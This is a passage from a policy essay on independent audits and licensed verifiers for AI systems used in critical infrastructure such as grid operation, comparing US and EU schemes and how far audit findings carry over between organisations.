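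The levels are for AI developers, but utilities could also grade audits by how much the auditor had to take on trust. A regulator could then distinguish an audit based on a vendor's documents from one in which the auditor chose the records and tested a copy of the system. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For the grid operator's assistant, a new model or a new tool permission could make the relevant finding expire.

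Publicly licensed verifiers, often called independent verification organisations, would assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues summarise several US laws and bills on such organisations and other outside audits. In September 2026 California created a framework for designating verifiers, but no developer or operator has to hire one. An Illinois law requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, but these audits cover only catastrophic risks. A bill in Congress would require licensed verifiers to assess such developers every six months. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five verifiers.

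Current designs mostly concern developers of advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verifiers should also assess organisations that deploy AI, because the danger depends on how they use it. The same model may need no outside verification when it drafts emails but may need it when it recommends switching actions. They want each finding to specify the model version, permitted uses, connected tools, human decision-makers and anything left out of the assessment. A finding should not automatically carry over to another organisation or an updated model.

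This is sound advice, but it makes the shortage of assessors worse. If a finding about one utility's assistant doesn't apply to another's, each utility needs its own assessment, and a new one after every major update. Verifiers could reduce the work by reusing results for identical parts, such as the model, and testing only what differs.

A licence doesn't guarantee independence either. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes about publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. A developer that can choose its evaluators or delay their reports still controls much of what outsiders learn. A utility could have the same control over a licensed verifier unless the verifier sends its report directly to the regulator.

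The schemes differ in whom they bind and whether anyone has to attack the system:

| Scheme | Whom it binds | Is an attack required? | Does it bind infrastructure operators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Mainly providers, from December 2027 | No outside attack | Lighter duties, unless they are the provider |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Model developers | Yes, but their own staff may carry it out | No |
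| EU financial-sector tests | Selected financial institutions | Yes, on live systems | Yes, in finance |
| North American grid standards | Electric utilities | No | Yes, though an advisory assistant may fall outside |
| CMMC since July 2026 | Defence contractors | No | Only those with relevant defence contracts |
| Illinois audit law | Large AI developers, from 2028 | Depends on the audit | No |
| California verifier framework | Organisations that seek the designation | Depends on the assessment | No, but they could hire a verifier |

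When a vendor turns a general-purpose model into a grid assistant, the model developer's audit may not cover the vendor's instructions and tools, and the utility's audit may leave out the product altogether. The utility can close this gap with a purchase contract that requires the vendor to supply a test copy, allow testers the utility chooses, and give notice before changing the model.
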